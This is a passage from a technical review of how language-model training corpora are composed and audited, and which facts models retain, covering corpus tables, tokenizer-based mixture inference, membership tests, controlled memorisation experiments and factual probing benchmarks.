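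Labels also show that quality filters, the small models developers use to score documents and keep the best ones, change the mix of content in a corpus. Wettig and colleagues compared a corpus before and after filtering with FineWeb-Edu, which scores educational value, and DCLM-fasttext, which scores similarity to a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both filters increased the shares of politics, health, history, and science and technology, though by different amounts. DCLM-fasttext kept more entertainment and games pages, comment sections, and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu did.

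To measure the effect of this shift, the researchers trained billion-parameter models on randomly chosen pages, mixed in the same proportions of topics and formats as each filter's output. Matching the proportions alone produced 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's average improvement on nine benchmarks, but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's, so the benefit of DCLM-fasttext depended more on which pages it chose within each category. A developer who reports only that a corpus was "filtered for quality" may therefore have greatly changed its subject matter without documenting it.

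Wettig and colleagues don't regard their categories as a "ground truth", and other divisions would be equally valid. For example, they put mathematics under science and technology, so their categories cannot show how much of the corpus is mathematics.

### What two open corpora contain

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus from Essential AI, has finer labels. It contains 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion web documents, each labelled in twelve categories, including subject, page type, reading level and depth of reasoning. The subject labels follow a free equivalent of the Dewey Decimal library system and narrow from broad areas (science) to fields (mathematics) to branches (algebra). A classifier with half a billion parameters labelled all the documents in about a week on 512 processors.

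The labels make it easy to measure rare material. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, the public web archive that most open corpora come from. In a trial on 104.6 million documents, selecting everything labelled as mathematics retrieved 98% of the pages from a list of trusted mathematics sites.

Other labels are less dependable. The developers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On random pages, the larger model used to train the classifier scored 0.88 for broad subject, 0.64 for the most detailed subject level and 0.52 for technical correctness. The classifier's average score was only slightly lower. Both models were compared with labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not from people, so the scores would not reveal mistakes that all these models share.

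Essential-Web is a collection of text that developers can select from. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the data used to train particular models. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, collected up to the end of 2024. Removing spam, pages in languages other than English and other unwanted material left 38.8 billion. About 67% of these were exact copies of others. Removing those copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion.

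The developers then sorted the pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 levels of quality, so that they could choose how much to take from each group. They added other sources to produce the main training mix:

| Source in *Olmo 3* | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
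| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers with mathematical typesetting | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

The developers included their code in the mix three times over and their text from mathematical web pages more than four times over, but used only about 55% of the web text. The proportions therefore reflect what the developers wanted the models to do as well as what people have written. Two shorter stages of training followed, with their own mixes of a hundred billion tokens or less.

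Wikipedia supplied most of the facts that Petroni, Calderon and their colleagues tested, but it makes up only one token in every 2,400. Many of its facts presumably also appear on other pages, and the source labels don't show which facts a page contains. Finding out how often the text mentions the Space Needle, for example, still requires searching the text itself, because the table only shows where the text came from.

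### What a tokenizer reveals

Most companies don't publish such tables, but many publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate the cost of a query. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that a tokenizer contains evidence about the text used to build it.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text and merges it into one token. It then recounts and merges again, tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer keeps the merges in order. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in computer code and rare elsewhere.

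Each merge restricts the possible mixes. Suppose that in equal samples of English and code, pair A occurs 8 times in the English and 2 times in the code, while pair B occurs 3 times in the English and 9 times in the code. If the algorithm merged A first, A must have been at least as frequent as B in the real data. With α as the share of English,

$$8\alpha + 2(1-\alpha)\ \ge\ 3\alpha + 9(1-\alpha)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \ge \tfrac{7}{12}\approx 58\%$$

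Thousands of merges give many such inequalities. The samples don't exactly match the original data, so no mix satisfies every inequality. Hayase and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the mix that violates them least.

They tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes of text. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for five languages. It was higher, about 1.3 points, for five types of English text, such as books and web pages, because these share much of their vocabulary. The method also depends on having suitable samples. With ten languages, using Wikipedia samples for tokenizers trained on general web text raised the typical error from about 0.015 to 1.7 points. Researchers who study a commercial tokenizer do not know how closely their samples match the tokenizer's training data.

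For commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that GPT-2's data was 99% English, which fits OpenAI's description. It estimated that code made up 63% of the data for GPT-3.5 and 58% for early versions of Claude, and that text in languages other than English made up 39% for GPT-4o. These are estimates of the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for the first LLaMA model, but the estimate from its tokenizer was 23%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different selection of text than it used to train the model.

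### What rarely trained tokens reveal

Tokens that almost never appear in a model's training data are direct evidence that this data differs from the data used to build the tokenizer. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, includes fragments of usernames that were frequent in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's. When a prompt contains one of these tokens, the model may produce nonsense.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find these tokens from the model's weights. A model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and many models have separate embeddings for reading and predicting tokens. A reading embedding changes substantially only when its token appears in the training text, so a rare token's stays small or shrinks towards zero. The prediction embeddings of tokens that never appear all move in a similar direction, because training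 keeps making those tokens less likely. Land and Bartolo rank tokens by these signs, then ask the model to repeat the most suspicious ones.

The signs could be checked against real token counts only for OLMo, whose corpus is public. They closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training, for both common and rare tokens. The most suspicious 2% of tokens included more than 90% of those the model failed to repeat.

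The number of neglected tokens also reflects how much the tokenizer's training data differed from the model's. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same corpus for both, had 10 confirmed cases. OLMo, which used the same tokenizer but a different corpus, had 178. The technique requires access to the weights, and it can reveal only that particular strings, such as a username, were rare, which is no guide to how much text the corpus contained on most topics.

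### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Neither method can determine whether a particular article or book was in the corpus. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) address this in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, using only a model's answers. They hide a word that is hard to guess from context and ask the model to restore it. In one example, a character in a novel rests her head on soft "loam". A reader who didn't know the book would be more likely to guess "grass" or "pillow".

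A small model, BERT, picks the words, choosing those that it assigns a low probability or ranks below many alternatives. In the test on fiction, a passage counted as memorised if the model under study restored at least two of these words. Half the passages came from popular books that the models had probably seen, and half from books published after their training data ended.

| Model tested by Ravichander and colleagues | Flagged passages that were from the popular books | Popular-book passages flagged |
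|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.6% | 63.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 64.4% | 7.0% |

If books were flagged at random, the first figure would be about 50%. GPT-4's result is well above that, but the two groups of books also differ in age and fame. The model could have learned a famous book's wording from quotations and reviews without training on the book itself.

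The method worked less well on news. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 100 articles that the New York Times had submitted as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI, and on 100 newer CNN articles. With the stricter selection of words, about 70% of the articles the method flagged were from the Times, but it flagged only 14 of the 100 Times articles.

A controlled experiment gave clearer results, because the researchers knew what the model had seen. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on science questions it was unlikely to have seen before, and the share of hidden words it restored rose from 17% to 90%. This is an easy case, though, because fine-tuning on a small set leaves a much stronger trace than a single appearance among trillions of tokens.

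In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) limit the expected share of false identifications among all the texts they select as training data. They compare each candidate with texts that the model is known not to have seen, then choose a cutoff that meets this limit. For a court, a list with a stated error rate is more useful than a score for each text. The guarantee still depends on finding unseen texts that are otherwise similar to the candidates, which was the weak point of the comparison between old and new books.

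All these tests look for traces of a text in the model. A text can be in the corpus without leaving a trace, so a negative result does not show that it was absent.

### The same corpus, different retention

A complete index of the corpus would establish what the text contained but not what the model learned from it. As the capacity estimates show, the weights don't have room for most of the details a search could find.

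Ravichander and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta trained on the same mix of data. On passages of fiction, the 70-billion-parameter model restored about seven times as many hidden words as the 7-billion-parameter model. A survey of the training text would not reveal this difference, because it would describe both models' data the same way.

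## Training experiments on which facts are kept

Facts that are common on the web also tend to appear in many wordings and on many kinds of page, so researchers can rarely tell from a finished model whether it retained a fact because of the repetition, the varied wording or the range of pages. They separate these influences by training models on text they have written, altered or annotated themselves. Every experiment takes at least one training run, so most of the models are small.

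### Facts a model stores but cannot use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography stating their birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program chose these details at random, except for the place of work, which followed from the employer. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

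The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies, for 540 passes through the whole set. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The training data had included biographies of the second half but no questions about them.

With one biography per person, the model reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters failed too, even after 1,350 passes. The results changed when the researchers varied the biographies:

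| Biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used for training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One wording, sentences in one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's activations at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only one version, a classifier's accuracy on the employer was just 2% until the word before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to recall the employer from the sentences leading up to it, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. When the model had seen five shuffled wordings, the classifiers could read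 all six details as soon as the person's name had appeared.

When the researchers mixed the questions about half of the people into the main training instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. When they varied only some people's biographies, answers about the rest also improved. A model's ability to answer questions about an obscure person therefore depends partly on how its corpus presents better-known people.

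Most of the single-version facts would appear to be missing in a question test, although the weights encode them. Calderon and colleagues found the same gap between encoding a fact and answering questions about it in much larger models.

### The reversal curse

The order in which a sentence presents a fact also affects whether a model can recall it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities. Some statements put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For these, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For statements that put the name first, it scored 50% in the trained direction and 0% in the other.

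Varied wording alone did not help the model recall facts in reverse, even with 30 paraphrases of each fact in the training data, all in the same order. After training on name-first statements, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. A model that has "A is B" in its prompt can work out "B is A", so the failure is not one of logic.

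*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes how training direction contributes to the reversal curse. The sentence "Seattle built the Space Needle" trains a left-to-right model to predict the tower from the city, but does not directly train it to predict the city from the tower.

Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded for only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when asked about her. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its post-training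 may have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. However, base versions of Llama, which have had no such post-training, showed the same gap.

Changing how a model trains can reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, against 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did much better on reversal tasks.

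These methods may just teach a model the same fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model could answer the reverse question only if its training had made it predict the entity the question asks for. Their measurements of its activations suggested that it stored the fact separately for each direction. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), recent analyses have found reversal failures even in models that can use the text on both sides of a gap.

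The gap between direct and reverse recall has narrowed in the strongest models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, reported that reverse lookups almost never worked in their controlled experiments and stated that their findings also applied to GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But Calderon and colleagues measured GPT-5's recall rate at 74% on reverse questions and 82.9% on direct ones. Large corpora state many well-known facts in both orders, which probably explains some of the improvement. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem will persist even in models trained on the entire internet, because so many facts appear only a few times.

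Calderon and colleagues take the models' success on multiple-choice questions to mean that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. But these questions list the candidate names, so a model can check each one in the direction it has learned, without having stored the reverse direction. The probability test that Berglund and colleagues used doesn't list the names, and the fine-tuned models showed no trace of the reverse association on it.

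### Planting passages in a real corpus

A corpus of invented biographies is tidy and very unlike web text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues instead added their own passages to web text. They trained eight models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on the ordinary corpus and one on the corpus with the added passages.

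The planted texts included excerpts from books, invented biographies, court cases, chat logs and benchmark questions. The researchers first removed 7,540 documents that matched these texts, so that the counts would be accurate. They then inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus. Because the number of copies was random, any consistent difference between texts with one copy and texts with 64 must come from the repetition.

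One test measured whether planted passages could be told from unplanted ones by how well the model predicted them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, trained on 500 billion tokens, the score on passages from little-read books was 0.54 after one copy, 0.56 after four, 0.73 after sixteen and nearly 1 after 64. This test could therefore hardly detect a passage that had appeared only once.

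With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less of almost every kind of text than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. The larger corpus also puts more training between one copy and the next, so forgetting may explain part of the effect. Either way, a phrase count from a corpus search means little without the size of the corpus. By contrast, increasing model size helped memorisation, as the 8-billion-parameter models memorised texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones.

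Another six models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, tested the effect of timing. When the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Earlier snapshots showed that the models could forget the texts once the copies stopped appearing. When all the copies appeared in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run, so models trained on the same documents in a different order can retain different ones.

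Models that had seen a benchmark question in one format did not do better when the researchers asked it in another, and more copies sometimes made them do worse. But when the researchers added paraphrased biographies to the training data, the models could supply the personal details across different wordings. This matches the effect Allen-Zhu and Li found, here in models with up to 8 billion parameters and with the biographies surrounded by ordinary web text.

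### Text that seems forgotten

*Hubble*'s early texts may not have disappeared completely, since its tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of text that a model had been trained on only once. They used saved snapshots of two public models, Pythia (1 billion parameters) and Amber (7 billion). To exclude trivial patterns, they kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink by more than a fifth.

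The researchers gave each snapshot the first 32 tokens of a sequence and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its output into the actual next 64. Most sequences were never memorised. For the rest, the count rose and fell as training continued, with no overall trend towards forgetting. Some sequences that were more than 50 edits from the original at step 10,000 came within 10 edits during the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not seen them again.

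Duan and colleagues then tried to recover such sequences without further training. They added a little random noise to all the model's weights, repeated this 200 times and kept the best output. This recovered many of the sequences that later reappeared on their own, but not sequences that had stayed unmemorised or that the model had yet to see. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness did not recover the hidden sequences. They had a noticeably lower loss than the others, though, so someone who already has a text can check whether it is hidden in the model by measuring its probability.

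Although these sequences were reported to appear only once, similar versions may also have been in the training data. The researchers excluded any sequence that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training text, but shorter overlaps could remain. Two of their examples, an automatic message from a chat channel and a website disclaimer, are the sort of text that exists in many slightly different versions. Training on those versions could have reinforced the model's memorization of the sequences.

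The two results are compatible because *Hubble* reports averages over all the planted texts, while Duan and colleagues picked out the few sequences that came back. If a catalogue is built by questioning or sampling a model, a passage missing from it may still be in the weights as a latent memory, and the next version of the model could produce it.

### Counting what a model has actually read

Researchers who plant texts in the training data can control exactly how often the model sees a fact, but they can study only the facts they plant. Another approach is to leave the corpus unchanged and record every fact the model encounters. Word searches miss rewordings and confuse things that share a name, since "Buffalo" could be a city, a football team or an animal.

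*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the mentions of people, places and other entities throughout English Wikipedia. It combined links added by Wikipedia's editors with software that identifies names and works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. The labels cover 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in 3.6 billion tokens. An AI model checked passages retrieved with these labels and judged that at least 97% concerned the right entity. The figure fell as low as 27% for a search that included alternative names and ignored capitals.

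The researchers trained twelve models, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, for one to six passes over this text. They tested them on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. The best predictor of a correct answer was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer. It did better than counts of either one alone or the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, a common measure of how well known something is. The models correctly answered 7.4% of all questions but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Larger models did better on pairs that appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

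Frequency did not fully explain which facts the model kept. The researchers tested the largest model every 20,000 steps and found that it both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts. It forgot about 5% of the facts that appeared in over 1,000 passages, yet learned about 8% of those that appeared in ten or fewer. Among the frequent facts, those it answered correctly were more likely to come from passages that named both entities instead of using "he" or "the team". This is only a correlation, and testing the cause would require replacing the pronouns with names and training the model again.

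The counts also predicted how easily a model's answer could be changed. Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. The model was more likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. A catalogue could therefore list two facts as equally correct even though a user could get the model to answer one of them wrongly much more easily than the other.

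Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, took existing questions and checked whether the training text answered them. They used nanochat, a family of small open models trained on 97 million educational web pages, and about 14,000 questions from two standard sets. For each question, a search engine retrieved the 100 most relevant pages, a program looked for the answer in them, and a language model judged whether the surrounding text answered the question. The last step was needed because a page can contain the answer by coincidence. For example, many pages mention Rihanna without identifying her as the subject of a Justin Bieber song.

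| Question set in *NanoKnow* | Answer appears in a retrieved page | Page really answers the question | Correct when the text has the answer | Correct when no answer was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 73.9% | 66.2% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages) | 78.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% | 1.5% |

The last two columns are for a model with 1.9 billion parameters that had to answer from memory. It rarely answered correctly when Gu and colleagues had not found the answer in the training text, and it missed most of the answers they had found. Some of the other questions were unanswerable for reasons unrelated to training, such as one that asked who won "last year's" basketball championship. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 pages as for answers found in one to five.

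The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, correctly answered under 1% of the questions even when the answer was in their training text. Gu and colleagues suggest that models of this size lack the capacity to memorise the facts. But those models scored only about 2% even when given the relevant page, so they may have been unable to answer questions whether or not they had stored the facts. The *LMEnt* model with 600 million parameters recalled frequently mentioned facts well, which also counts against the capacity explanation.

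### Explanations compared with paraphrases

Allen-Zhu and Li tested facts that fit in a single sentence. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn more complex material. They collected 36 recent documents, divided equally among computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They then used a language model to explain the content of each document in other terms, as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They call these versions auxiliary views.

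The researchers continued the training of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, adding the material in each of 100 training steps alongside ordinary web text. Every version of the experiment used the same number of tokens about the documents, so adding auxiliary views meant fewer repetitions of the original. The test had factual questions, based on individual sentences of the original, and inference questions, which required combining statements. These are the multiple-choice results for the 7-billion-parameter model in the version closest to its original training:

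| What Lee and colleagues added to the training | Factual questions correct | Inference questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Surprisingly, the model did best on facts from the originals (first column) when it was trained on the auxiliary views without the originals, even though the auxiliary views contained the exact answer phrases less often. However, it gave those phrases a lower probability than the model trained on the originals did. A test for verbatim text and a test of understanding would therefore rank the two models in opposite orders.

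Auxiliary views made little difference to the 1-billion-parameter model, but their benefit grew with model size from 7 billion parameters upwards. The benefit didn't depend on a strong model writing the views, as eleven set-ups for generating them all led to scores between 38.5% and 40.5%. Explanations written by people gave similar results, but the researchers tried them for only two documents.

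The study also helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed about paraphrasing. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it helped a great deal, while Hoyeon Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that it could hurt. The two teams used very different batch sizes. Batch size is the number of text sequences a model processes before each change to its weights. With small batches, a model trained repeatedly on the original text improved for about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse, and paraphrases delayed the decline. With large batches, each step included enough other text to prevent the decline, so paraphrases added almost nothing on inference questions.

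### How far this applies to frontier models

The largest corpus that researchers controlled from the start in these experiments had 500 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's main training mix has 5.93 trillion. Matching the relative frequency of 16 copies of a text in *Hubble*'s smaller corpus would take about 950 copies in Olmo 3's mix. But larger models memorise from fewer copies, and nobody has published a comparable experiment showing how corpus size and model size balance out at frontier scale, so the copy counts from these experiments should not be applied to frontier models.

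Some conclusions from small models have not held for larger ones. Going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters barely helped the *LMEnt* models with rare facts, yet Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models encode obscure Wikipedia facts almost as often as popular ones. Researchers who tested auxiliary views only up to 1 billion parameters would have concluded that they don't work. The failures in the synthetic experiments were near-total because the researchers showed each fact in only one order or one wording, whereas famous facts appear on the web in both orders and in hundreds of wordings.

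The synthetic results are a better guide to the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely. If only one local newspaper article names a building's architect, a model may be able to continue that article but fail to answer a question about the architect. A catalogue built with only one form of question will miss these facts most often, and because there are so many of them, it could miss a large share of what the model holds. Using several wordings, asking in both directions, and prompting with the opening of a likely source text would find more of them.

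The direction of the main effects has held up better than their size. The *LMEnt* and nanochat models both recalled more frequent facts more easily, though they were trained on different text and tested with different questions. Fine-tuned GPT-3 failed completely when facts were reversed, and GPT-5 still has a reversal gap of nine percentage points. The effect of timing has the weakest support, because *Hubble* tested it only in 1-billion-parameter models with a single stage of training. Frontier models are trained in several stages, and developers may determine which facts a model keeps by saving certain documents for the last stage.

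## Testing models with fixed sets of questions

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can still question the finished model. The oldest method is to collect questions with known answers, ask the model each one and count the correct replies. The count depends not only on what the model has retained but also on how well the questions are worded and whether the model guesses or refuses to answer.

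### Turning a database into questions

One of the first such tests was LAMA (Language Model Analysis), which Petroni and colleagues built in 2019 and used to compare BERT with older systems. They took triples from sources such as Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote one template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for places of birth. They filled in the subject S, left the object O blank, and had the model rank about 21,000 possible words. The model passed if it ranked the right word first. Every answer had to be a single token, which ruled out answers such as "New York".

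The larger BERT averaged 32.3% on the Wikidata facts, but its scores varied widely between types of relation. When each subject has exactly one object and each object exactly one subject, as with countries and capitals, BERT scored 74.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 1.8%, so BERT must have retained a lot about these pairs. When subjects and objects can both have many partners, as with countries that maintain diplomatic relations, BERT scored 24.3%, barely above the 22.0% from always giving the most common answer. The 74.5% score is based on only two relations and 937 facts, though.

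BERT's wrong answers were usually of the right type. Asked who develops the JDK, a set of programming tools, it ranked IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia above the correct answer, Oracle. Its top ten predictions included the right word for about 60% of the facts.

### One fact, several wordings

The LAMA template for occupations was "[S] is a [O] by profession". For the politician Paul Toungui, BERT's first choice was "lawyer", and "politician" was not in its top five. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) uses the same template, with Obama as the subject, as an example of an unclear question, and suggests that "Obama worked as a" might get a better answer. A researcher who uses only the first wording cannot tell whether a wrong answer comes from the wording or from the model lacking the fact.

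The wording of the answer matters too. BERT completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", which counted as wrong because the listed answer was "dog". In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), a model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.04 when it contained the word "devoted" and 0.94 when it contained "dedicated". To address this, the researchers paraphrased each answer by translating it into another language and back, then added up the probabilities of all the versions.

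Other researchers tried to find better questions automatically, which is called prompt optimisation. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) describes collecting alternative wordings by mining text and paraphrasing existing prompts. The best single wording for each relation raised the smaller BERT's score on LAMA from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several wordings raised it to 39.6%. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that putting a few solved examples before the question also improved results sharply.

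A new prompt can score higher without uncovering more knowledge. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* warns that optimised prompts may fit the distribution of answers in the test. For example, a prompt that makes "English" and "French" more likely will raise the score on questions about official languages, even if it brings out nothing about any particular country.

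Other researchers made the questions harder. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes putting a misleading word in front of a question, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". The researchers did this only to questions BERT had answered correctly, so any new mistake came from the added word. BERT did much worse on the altered questions, so a fixed test can also overstate how reliably a model recalls a fact.

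### Popular and obscure facts

A model's score depends on which facts a test includes at least as much as on how they are worded. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted, for each question, the training documents that mentioned the entities in both the question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters did better on questions with more such documents, and the researchers found both correlational and causal evidence for this link. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents.

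*Head-to-Tail* (2023) showed the same decline from popular to obscure entities in GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Even on popular entities, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly. Models have improved a great deal since, and the strongest now encode even the obscure Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. A test of current models therefore needs facts much more obscure than those in LAMA.

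### A test built on obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. "Incompressible" means a model cannot work out the answer from other facts. For instance, a model might guess that a university was founded after 1500, but picking the exact year still takes about 9 bits of information.

Li assigned the questions to tiers by giving them to six models of increasing strength. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that answers it correctly. Li dropped about 15% of the questions because a stronger model failed where a weaker one had succeeded, which often means the answer is ambiguous.

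| Tier | First model to answer correctly | Its parameters | Gain in accuracy for every tenfold increase in model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 | 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 | 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 7.7 points |
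| 7 | None of the six | – | 2.2 points |

The last column covers models with public weights. Nearly all of them pass tier 1 and nearly all fail tier 7, so neither tier separates them well.

Li first had GPT-5 write questions at each level of difficulty, but about 82% of them fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li asked for. Li concludes that a model cannot reliably write questions beyond its own knowledge, since it would have to supply answers it doesn't have. The result also suggests that GPT-5's questions fell well short of its own limits, much as a researcher with availability bias tests only the facts that come to mind. Tier 2 questions are those a model with 7.6 billion parameters can answer, while GPT-5 itself scored 43.9% on tier 6.

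Li took most of the facts for the harder tiers from outside sources. Wikidata supplied 557 questions, many of them about founding years. In another 345, the model had to name a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. Naming only the field earned half a point, because the field is easy to guess.

### Recall, model size and release date

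A model's overall score A is the average of its scores on the seven tiers. Li compared it with the number of parameters N, in billions, for 93 models with public weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A straight line fitted the scores well once model size was on a logarithmic scale:

$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + \beta \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad N = 10^{(A-\beta)/0.159}$$

Here β is a constant. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). The second form of the equation can be used to estimate a model's size when its developer keeps that size secret. To check this, Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and estimated its size from the others. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three.

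Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few for each token. Among the 41 such models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and the number active for each token explained 41%. This makes sense if different subnetworks store different facts. However, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that the active counts in Li's first version covered a narrow range, which weakens any correlation with them. When they instead compared errors in estimated size, the errors were only slightly smaller for total parameters than for active ones.

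Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month at a fixed size, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to +0.33, so a gain of up to 4 points a year remains possible. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. Scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, barely changed, though Li had results for only ten models.

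This lack of improvement contradicts a simple extension of the "densing law", the claim that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves every few months. The extension would predict a gain of 1.29 points a month on Li's questions. Sturb and LawrenceC analysed the data in several other ways, and the result held each time. They point out that the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts.

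### Why a famous subject can have obscure facts

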